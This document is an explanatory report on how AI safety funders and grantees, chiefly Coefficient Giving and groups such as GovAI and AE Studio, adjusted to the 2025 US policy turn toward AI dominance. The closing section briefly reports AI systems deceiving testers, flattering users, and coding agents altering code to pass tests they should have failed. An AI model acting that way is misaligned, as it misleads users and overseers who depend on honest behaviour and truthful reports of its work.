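# How AI safety funders and grantees responded to the 2025 US turn to AI dominance

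## The 2025 change in US AI policy and the AI safety groups it affected

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a very capable system escaping human control. AI companies do part of that work. Much of the rest, especially the policy work, depends on a fairly small number of philanthropies and wealthy donors. These are the funders, and the organisations they support are the grantees.

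In 2023 and 2024, the federal government was receptive to AI safety funders and grantees. President Joe Biden's administration wanted to know what the most powerful AI models could do, and it ordered developers to report on them. In January 2025, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and gave AI policy a different aim, which his orders call dominance. The dominance frame is the view that US AI policy should chiefly aim to stay ahead of every rival, above all China, and that rules that slow companies endanger that aim. Within five months, the government had removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute.

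### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel it with a signature. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's full text, is 36 pages long and covers subjects including jobs, civil rights, privacy and health care. One short part sets requirements for developers of powerful models.

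That part concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. AI safety researchers had already discussed the third worry for years.

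A company that was building such a model, or planned to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its training plans and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected the weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until Commerce set more detailed criteria, these requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report those clusters too. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

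These rules only required companies to report information. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and they did not have to pass the tests whose results they reported.

The reporting requirement for AI developers had a weak legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. In January 2024, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the act to compel reports from developers. They did this through a survey, according to the law firm Akin's note *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Commerce proposed a standing rule only in September 2024, and Biden left office before it became final.

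### What lapsed and what survived

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was item (ggg) in a list of revocations in Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

Sources disagree somewhat about how much this changed at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* describes the immediate effect as small, because agencies had already finished nearly all the tasks Biden had set them. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, distinguishes between finished and unfinished work. Finished documents, such as federal guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, were likely to stay in use. Draft rules were frozen, including the reporting rule for developers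 and a companion rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models and wrote guidance, survived because Commerce had set it up under its own older powers, not under Biden's order.

The Council's assessment is fair for the agencies' tasks but less so for the duty on developers, because no final rule kept that duty in force after the order was revoked.

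The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that two orders from Biden's last weeks, on data centres and on cybersecurity, remained in force. Frazier suggested in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) that Trump may have spared the data-centre order because he wanted the industry to grow. In April, the administration reissued the rules for the government's own use of AI. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) found that the new versions kept a chief AI officer in each agency and a process for "high-impact" uses, but softened the risk management requirements.

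### From safety to dominance

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which committed the government to keeping and extending the country's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated reasons were that this would make the US safer and its economy more competitive, and would help people to flourish. Officials had to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order, suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. Eric Gastfriend, the executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that the order was a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy, and that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's policies.

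Vice President JD Vance argued for the new policy on 11 February at an international summit in Paris. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and Vance played on the name by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that AI will make workers more productive and that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off. He also argued that restrictions favour large companies because small ones cannot bear the cost of compliance, and that some firms simply block European users to avoid the EU's privacy law. In his most widely repeated line, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but building power plants and chip factories would. Vance added that he did not mean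 that all safety concerns "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) recorded in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* but most retellings omit.

In June, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explaining in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The institute's job also partly changed. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign rules. It was also to keep testing American models, under voluntary agreements, for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits evasion of human control, the last danger listed in Biden's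 order, although "such as" leaves room for it.

Supporters and opponents of the institute both saw the change as continuity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had predicted a new name in January, welcomed what MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the continuation of the institute's core mission. In *Initiative #7* (2025), the conservative media group MRC Free Speech America complained that Trump had rebranded the institute instead of dismantling it.

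The AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed on 23 July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's page on the plan, gives its aim as winning a race for global dominance and lists three pillars: faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The last step of the year concerned the states. Congress had considered a ban on most state AI laws during 2025 without passing one, and on 11 December Trump acted alone, with Executive Order 14365. Its object was preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a race with adversaries "for supremacy" and blames a patchwork of 50 state regimes for slowing American companies down. It works through several levers:

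- The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for federal standards that could displace state ones.
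- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to spare state laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure and on states' own use of AI.

Those exemptions limit only the draft bill. The order does not extend them to the task force.

The part of the order that mattered most to safety groups was a clause on laws that make developers disclose or report information in ways that might violate free speech rights. The groups had begun to win disclosure requirements from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and New York has a nearly identical law. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, many legal experts expect the order to be challenged in court, since the Constitution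 gives the power of preemption to Congress, but it may discourage new state laws whatever the courts decide. In 2026 Trump returned to model testing with an order for voluntary checks, which Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* describes.

### Why safety groups had so much to lose

AI safety made real gains in 2023 and 2024. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists them: summits in Britain and Seoul, safety institutes in several countries, a network linking those institutes, and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies that even covered testing for "self-replicating" models. Sixteen leading companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.

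Almost none of this was binding law. It came from experts advising ministers, officials and company executives who were willing to listen, and in the US it lasted only as long as those officials stayed in office. Safety groups had foreseen this risk. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had asked the previous Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into statute, and members of both parties sponsored bills to do so, but none passed.

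The word "safety" had also become a liability. The Republican platform of July 2024, quoted in Fortune (2024), promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Later that year Senator Ted Cruz, soon to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Justice Department to look into foreign influence on US AI policy. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) shows that his evidence included the agreement between the American and British governments to align their testing of AI models, which a safety researcher would have considered a clear success. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, sought the institute's records on "misinformation" and "bias" to find out whether the institute had suppressed speech, according to the group's *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers*.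 In April 2025 Cruz opened an inquiry into a nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, and its federal grants. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* ties "so-called 'safety' standards" to "Biden-era censorship around race and gender".

This was more than a misunderstanding. Kraus grants that people do use "AI safety" for work on misinformation, diversity and climate change, and Biden's order covered both weapons risks and "equity and civil rights". Attacks on the equity work could therefore also harm the work on weapons risks. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the institute, removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of partner scientists.

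Two facts suggest that the defeat was not purely partisan. The German Marshall Fund counts AI safety as a rare subject on which the parties partly agree, provided the discussion is about specific harms such as deepfakes or catastrophic misuse. The retreat from strict AI rules had also begun outside the US before Trump won. France turned against strict EU rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, when it had a promising AI company of its own to protect. Safety groups therefore could not count on a new president to restore the conditions of 2023.

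### The funders, the grantees and the law

Many AI safety donors and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The table lists the main funders and the kinds of organisation involved.

| Role | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety; its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
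| Funder | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organises grants, largely with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Funder and campaigner | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Campaigns under its own name and also makes grants |
| Think tanks | Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Study policy and brief officials |
| Research groups | Redwood Research; METR | Study and test AI systems |
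| Advocacy groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Press lawmakers for particular measures |
| Political committees | The super PACs of the Public First network | Spend money on elections |

US law limits what each type of group may do. Most think tanks and research groups are charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A charity may not campaign for or against any candidate, but it may do some lobbying. Under the test that many choose, it can spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly budget on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Private foundations face a penalty tax if they lobby at all, though they can give general support to charities that do. Advocacy groups usually take another legal form, which lets them lobby without limit and do some election work, but their donors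 can't deduct their gifts. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

For charities, "lobbying" means trying to influence legislation, so advising an executive agency about a test, a standard or an executive order does not count. Advising agencies had succeeded under Biden, and it was also the work that tax-deductible money could fund most freely. Once the agencies stopped listening, the remaining ways to influence policy were through Congress, state legislatures and elections, where the use of that money is limited.

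### Three responses

Groups began to adjust within weeks. Some of the groups that Tech Brew contacted after the Paris summit for *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* were already making their case in the administration's terms. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presented chip export controls as good for both safety and innovation, and Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute cited "strategic advantage over China" alongside preventing catastrophe. This is the security frame, which presents AI safety work as a way to protect the nation against misuse, theft, sabotage and unreliable systems, and as a condition of American leadership.

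Others publicly opposed the AI race itself, not only the way the government runs it, because they consider the race dangerous whoever is ahead. A third response was to seek political power outside the federal agencies, among voters, state legislators and conservatives with their own reasons to distrust AI companies.

One organisation can belong to more than one of these camps. For example, a group may brief CAISI on the theft of model weights and back a state transparency bill in the same month. A campaigner who wants the AI race to stop may also find the most receptive audience in a conservative church.

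## What the main funders changed in their grants, staff and language

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety, so it has more influence than any other donor over which of these responses can grow. Between January 2025 and autumn 2026, it multiplied its AI safety grants, gave its AI programme a more hopeful name and hired a new head of US policy. The increase in grants had little to do with the change in US policy. The new name and the hire probably had more to do with it, though Coefficient Giving has mostly given other reasons for both.

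### Where the extra money went

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

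The description of those totals does not mention policy, and Coefficient Giving publishes no separate figure for it, but its job advertisements give a rough idea of the scale. In autumn 2025 it expected a new policy adviser who made grants to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year (*Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*). By the summer of 2026 it expected each new AI policy grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more (*Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*). These figures are expectations for new hires rather than records of spending, but a funder planning to cut policy work would be unlikely to advertise them.

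Grants for technical research are easier to trace. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the technical safety team's grants more than tripled in 2025. If the letter and the September post count grants in the same way, that team accounts for about three-fifths of the year's total increase.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
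|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | More than $1 billion expected |
| Technical safety team only | $46 million | $157 million | No figure |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million by September |
| US AI policy | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The grants that Coefficient Giving singled out in September 2026 also went to research, and none went to a group that exists mainly to persuade Congress or the White House. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, pays for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Redwood Research was to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got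 $10 million to start an institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after the funder first discussed it with him.

Coefficient Giving says it is growing because AI is progressing quickly, which may leave only a few years to prepare, and because it expects new donors, largely from AI companies. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the funder wants them to start growing before that money arrives.

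Grant growth in 2025 is consistent with this explanation. AI grants grew by a factor of 2.1, and biosecurity grants, which pay for work against pandemics and engineered germs, grew by a factor of 2.2. If federal AI policy had driven the increase, AI grants should have grown faster than grants in fields that the policy hardly touched. The comparison is imperfect because people worried about AI also worry about AI-designed germs. But the funder was also expanding its work on global health and farm animals in 2026, which a White House order on AI would not explain.

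Funding for technical safety also increased for a separate reason. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, had spent too slowly on technical safety and was "playing catchup". He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier research grants. With more capable models, researchers had since become able to test predictions about dangerous behaviour that they could previously only argue about.

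Politics may still have affected the mix. In the same review, Berger called progress on policy in 2024 disappointing and technical research "increasingly fruitful", and a funder that believes both has a reason to prefer research. He also told Smith that philanthropy should build expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", which is a political reason of sorts, but a general one. Berger complained that government testing institutes struggle to keep staff, in Britain and other countries as well as the US.

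### What the funder thought had gone wrong

Berger published his review on 6 March 2025, about six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. None of the setbacks he described was an act of the new administration, and all but one dated from before 2025. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. The Senate's much-discussed 2023 forums on AI were followed by no meaningful legislation in 2024. An organised lobby against AI safety rules had appeared, and Berger had not expected opposition on that scale. The one setback from 2025 was the Paris summit, where the French hosts sidelined safety.

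He also wondered whether safety advocates had caused some of this themselves through "avoidable oversteps". He noted that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he thought opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging. Many grantees would reach a different explanation later in the year. If safety groups had made unnecessary enemies, a funder had to change how it and its grantees behaved under any president, whereas if the trouble came from a hostile president, it could wait for the next election.

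Open Philanthropy's practical response was modest. It expected a director of government relations and two senior communications officers to start within about a month, and it intended to say more publicly about its own work. Searches for senior staff usually take months, so it had probably decided on these posts before it knew much about the new administration's AI policy.

A month later, in April 2025, it granted about $11.5 million to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Despite its disappointment with policy, it had evidently not abandoned that kind of work, and the grant rules out a general retreat into laboratory research in the first months of the Trump administration. The grant is weaker evidence about strategy than its size suggests, since a funder can renew its support for an established group without changing its view of Washington.

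In his annual letter of March 2026, Berger wrote at length about AI but did not discuss the White House's AI Action Plan or Trump's order for a campaign against state AI laws, both of which had already been issued. He did mention government policy elsewhere, naming cuts in government development aid as one reason the funder was finding more good opportunities. On AI, he focused on how accurate the people who expected rapid progress had been, and on a new team under Claire Zabel that plans for the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution, arrives within a few years. The staff departures he reported, including Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, were in long-range AI strategy, not Washington policy.

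### A new name and a change of vocabulary

On 15 October 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". According to its *AI Program Update* (2025), the new name was meant to correct some people's mistaken belief that the funder opposed AI or technology in general. The funder described itself as "strongly pro-technology" and pointed to its grants for scientific research and economic growth. It said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it chose grants, and that most of the money would still go to preventing catastrophes.

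In a companion post to the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take human extinction from AI seriously, Open Philanthropy said its view of the danger had not changed. It still found extinction through loss of control over AI "scarily plausible" and still wanted "emergency brake" mechanisms. It said it had chosen the new name because it also cared about other risks and about the benefits of AI, so a name that mentioned only risk described its grants poorly.

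The two posts are consistent with each other, and neither mentions the administration. But the funder distanced itself from the charge of hostility to technology three months after the White House had made speed the aim of federal AI policy. Its links to effective altruism had also already made it a target for industry critics. That climate probably played some part. The funder did not adopt the administration's terms, however. "Navigating" could describe slow progress as well as fast, and the announcement does not mention beating China.

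A better check on priorities is the funder's open call for AI governance proposals, because it spanned the change of government. Berger listed it among the work of 2024, when it already covered six subject areas, and it closed on 25 January 2026. The final version, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, still had six:

- technical tools for governance, such as tests of models and protection for their weights
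- detailed government policy proposals
- the safety practices of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis, including forecasts and studies of how AI could cause a catastrophe

In the call's international item, Coefficient Giving asked for paths to "effective, broad, and multilateral AI governance", which fits badly with a race for dominance. It also described itself as nonpartisan, welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum and encouraged women and people of colour to apply. A funder rewriting its documents to please this administration would have had reason to remove that encouragement, and probably the international item too. Coefficient Giving closed the call because it wanted staff to spend less time reading applications and more time looking for gaps in the field and creating projects to fill them.

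The security frame is most visible in recruitment. When Coefficient Giving advertised for policy advisers in Washington in October 2025, it set them four initial goals: transparency about what the most advanced systems can do, security standards for those systems, tests for national security risks, and institutions able to anticipate "potential security risks". It wanted applicants who could build bipartisan relationships and "make strategic pivots" as the policy landscape changed. The goals overlap heavily with the job Lutnick had given CAISI four months earlier, so an adviser could pursue them without asking the administration to change its mind. But they overlap partly because the administration had kept the old institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks.

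By January 2026 Coefficient Giving was also recruiting someone to fund opinion polls, spokesperson training, coalition building and advertising campaigns about AI, according to its job advertisement *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance team, had explained the thinking behind such work in a personal post under his forum name, lukeprog. He considered a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also thought that most concrete progress so far, including export controls on chips and the network of government safety institutes, had come from dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. The funder's two job advertisements reflect his view that public argument might be necessary but could never be enough.

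### Grants to conservative and security organisations

Half a year before Republicans took over the government, Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, was ending its support for one of the few conservative think tanks it had backed on the subject. In June 2023 it gave $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, for policy research and advocacy on AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation*. In July 2024 it recommended another $423,500 as an "exit grant", according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation*. An exit grant gives an organisation some time to find other donors. This is the clearest case against the funder having moved towards the new administration, since such a move should have increased its grants to conservative groups after January 2025.

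Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for most of what Coefficient Giving recommends. Between Trump's election and his inauguration, Muehlhauser confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundary as fuzzy and possibly temporary, and his team sent such proposals to other donors. He said this work had enough money, with millions of dollars available and perhaps tens of millions, but that years of searching had turned up only a few right-of-centre projects that looked good enough.

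Other forum members doubted this. One argued that outside donors reject most of the proposals they receive, so a group that moves towards the right still risks losing the field's biggest source of money. The critic also suspected that Muehlhauser's team found few good projects because it did not know most of the people who could run them. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently helped such work find funding. He added that Good Ventures already paid for many people who deal with Republicans, such as the fellows the Horizon programme places in government offices, and that they would probably work with Republicans more once the party held both Congress and the presidency.

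Both sides may be right, because they were talking about different things. Good Ventures could be willing to pay a nonpartisan expert to brief a Republican senator and still decline to fund a conservative group that campaigns in its own name. Such a refusal would matter more to a young conservative who is deciding whether to start a group of that kind.

The public grants database is too incomplete to show how much changed after 2025. Berger explained that it generally leaves out grants that other donors make on the funder's advice. Support for right-of-centre groups would come through those grants, so the lack of a visible increase is weak evidence that there was none. The database also leaves out more money than before, because funding from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all the funder's causes.

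Grants to security institutions are easier to follow, and they began long before the turn to AI dominance. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an early account of the programme, mentions support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, partly so that they could advise governments on technological competition between great powers. In September 2025 the funder gave $10 million over three years to RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military. Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, a copy of the database entry, describes the purpose as better ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Such tests produce the kind of evidence CAISI needs, but that evidence is equally useful to a government that wants strict rules. Open Philanthropy's years of funding for national security expertise gave its grantees a head start once officials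 came to prefer the language of national security.

### A policy chief from the pro-growth camp

The clearest change in US policy work came in July 2026, eighteen months after the revocation, when Coefficient Giving created the post of managing director of public policy and appointed Caleb Watney. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he took over US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports causes such as housing and innovation. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that works to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress, and had earlier worked at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and the free-market R Street Institute.

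Muehlhauser had run the US AI policy portfolio, and he helped recruit Watney to take it over. Muehlhauser's team kept the rest of its work and became "AI Governance & International Policy". It may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes that Watney will eventually run the whole US portfolio. For the first time, the person in charge of its AI policy work in Washington is also responsible for a programme meant to speed up growth.

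Watney set out his plans for the job in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He doubts that any single law, treaty or technical discovery will make AI safe, and he thinks it is surprisingly hard to know which technical limits would be worth enforcing today. Large policy changes tend to come suddenly after a shock, as when the Soviet launch of Sputnik led the US to create NASA within a year. He therefore wants funders to prepare detailed proposals in advance, train people who can judge them and build institutions that can act when a shock comes. The changes he wants include independent auditors for AI companies, an accident investigator modelled on the one for transport, and a Congress with enough expertise to oversee the executive branch's own use of AI.

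Politics is more central to Watney's plan than to Berger's letters. He warns that if an idea becomes identified with one faction, the other side will define itself against it, and that the next administration may gut what the last one built. Roughly that happened to Biden's AI order, though Watney does not name it. He wants cross-party coalitions that can outlast a change of government. He offers CAISI as an example of uncontroversial work. He argues that about $84 million a year would let it carry out the tasks that Trump's own AI Action Plan gives it, and he sees essentially no downside, whatever one believes about the future of AI. The advertisement for his new team also said Coefficient Giving was looking for people who could build support for AI governance that "survives changes in power".

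Watney writes that he takes catastrophic risks seriously and is "not at all confident" that the country is on the right track to handle them, so his appointment does not mean the funder has given up on safety. If evidence of danger mounts, he wants the field to be ready to back, within a couple of years, measures that would seem radical now. The funder's interest in growth also predates 2026. It had supported the Institute for Progress since the think tank's early days, and it was funding campaigns to build more housing a decade ago.

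Watney wants AI policy grantmakers to engage with jobs, children's safety, drug approval, energy and competition between companies, partly because the same Congress will legislate on all of them and partly because a coalition may need a hopeful story about AI to hold together. He insists that the worst cases will stay in view, but the staff is already short of time, so the new topics will presumably take some attention from existing work. His strategy also leaves little obvious room for groups that want to stop the AI race, since they are asking for the kind of decisive limit that he thinks nobody yet knows how to draw.

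### Other funders, and a grantee that moved towards Washington

Coefficient Giving's choices are not a reliable guide to what other donors did, and there is much less evidence about those donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses temporary evaluators from the AI safety community to choose among applicants, so it has less of a fixed strategy to compare from year to year. It seems more comfortable funding conservative groups. Longterm Wiki lists a further grant to the Foundation for American Innovation that appears to come from the fund. There is no good public evidence of how Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, responded to the new policy. FLI took the most confrontational position of the major funders.

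Some smaller donors responded to the US–China race by offering to fund work on "middle powers", countries that do not lead AI development but supply chips, data centres, talent or independent testing. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered around $10 million for this work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites projects on how such countries can gain leverage, use it to make AI safer and help the great powers coordinate. For instance, they might act as neutral parties who verify an agreement. The sum is about one per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year, but the approach is distinct because it does not depend on who holds power in Washington.

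The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, summarised its plans in general terms in its *Annual Report 2024*: a bigger team, faster research and policy work, and better organisational infrastructure. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a larger presence in Washington among GovAI's main aims for 2026, along with new lines of research and training for careers outside research and policy. GovAI attributes these plans to advances in AI and growing demand for its work, not to Trump.

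GovAI is a long-standing grantee of Open Philanthropy, the main funder, which awarded it about $3.4 million in two grants in February 2025, after $1 million in two grants the previous November. GovAI chose to expand in Washington, although it had enough money to expand almost anywhere.

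## The case for presenting AI safety as security and American leadership

Groups that chose to work in Washington, as GovAI did, needed something to say to officials who no longer wanted to hear about safety. The security frame gave them an argument with four steps:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, so the government now in office will make many of the decisions that matter most.
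2. That government cares about staying ahead of China, about the theft of American technology and about weapons that work as ordered.
3. Many safety measures serve those aims. Spies find a well-guarded laboratory harder to rob, and an army can rely on an AI system only if it does what its commanders intend.
4. Advocates should therefore argue for those measures on those grounds.

People can make this argument honestly. An official who worries only about Chinese spies and an advocate who worries about AI escaping human control can support the same security standard. The argument's first step is also hard to dismiss, because anyone who expects very powerful AI before January 2029, when Trump's term ends, can't simply wait for a friendlier president.

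Most of the disagreement is about the third step, because "many" is vague. The measures that suit the administration might be the ones that do least to keep AI under control.

The argument attracted people who had not always worked together. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, held a policy conference in Washington in mid-2025 with the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation. At the conference, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, called for an alliance "between acceleration and altruism", according to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025).

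### Alignment as better engineering

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made an early version of the case in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in November 2024. Its staff had spent the months before the election talking to Republican lawmakers, congressional aides and think tank researchers. They thought few others were doing so, since fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in their survey called themselves conservative.

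They explained the technology before asking for anything. They described how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model, and how reliably models improve with more computing power. They also gave examples of weak security at leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. By their account, lawmakers who understood this began proposing measures themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute.

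AE Studio also connected alignment to American power. It argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most mental work as well as people, would threaten American sovereignty if nobody could control it, wherever it was built. The country that solved alignment first could win "lasting technological dominance" rather than just a race to build a machine it couldn't control. The company wanted a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and didn't ask for a slowdown or limits on open-source models.

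The account of those meetings is encouraging but short on evidence. It names no lawmaker who changed a vote, and a warm reception may reflect politeness rather than agreement. AE Studio also had an interest in the outcome because it does the kind of unconventional research it wanted the government to fund. It disclosed this and said it had at first been reluctant to lobby for its own line of work.

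The larger problem is that the political case depends on a technical claim. The "alignment tax" is researchers' term for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. AE Studio predicted that the new government would not tolerate a significant tax, so it hoped for a negative one, meaning alignment methods that make a system more capable.

In early 2025, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* offered evidence that alignment can improve AI systems. It compares alignment to weapons programmes in which a constraint turned out to be an advantage. The F-16's designers, for example, insisted on a light fighter when many officers wanted a heavy one, and the light one fought better. The essay's best AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give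 answers like the highly rated ones. Researchers developed the method to make models less harmful, but every major AI company now uses it because it makes a better product.

The essay then lists ten recent papers, which support less than AE Studio claims. Five are mainly about getting more correct answers by checking each step of a calculation, learning to criticise wrong solutions, rewarding correct intermediate steps, improving answers that draw on retrieved documents, and evolving better plans through repeated attempts. A company with no interest in safety would want these methods too. Another paper is about reducing the alignment tax of human feedback by averaging a model's weights from before and after that training, which is evidence that the tax is positive but that engineers can shrink it.

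None of the ten results, as AE Studio summarises them, concerns the danger that most worries safety researchers, a capable system that behaves well in tests and pursues other goals later. The F-16 comparison doesn't cover this danger, because trials will reveal a fighter that turns badly but might not reveal a deceptive model. Human feedback has a related weakness, because people often reward answers that please them. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI noted in December 2025 that OpenAI had withdrawn a model update for excessive flattery, and that coding agents still altered code to pass tests they should have failed. He thought many customers would accept a slightly weaker model that didn't lie about finishing a task, but customers can't see how models compare on this.

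AE Studio concedes that not every alignment method pays for itself, but claims that enough do to refute the assumption that safety is always a net cost. The evidence supports this limited claim. But if alignment pays for itself, companies have a reason to do it without government help. AE Studio answers that companies neglect risky research whose benefits would spread to the whole field, which is a standard and sound reason for public funding.

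However, this argument supports grants better than it supports rules. The essay proposes computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that adopt good alignment methods, with no penalty for those that don't. It also proposes AI agents that do alignment research. Its closest proposal to a rule would require computing centres on federal land or with federal funding to reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment work. If the methods that prevent disaster turn out to be expensive, none of these proposals would make a reluctant company use them.

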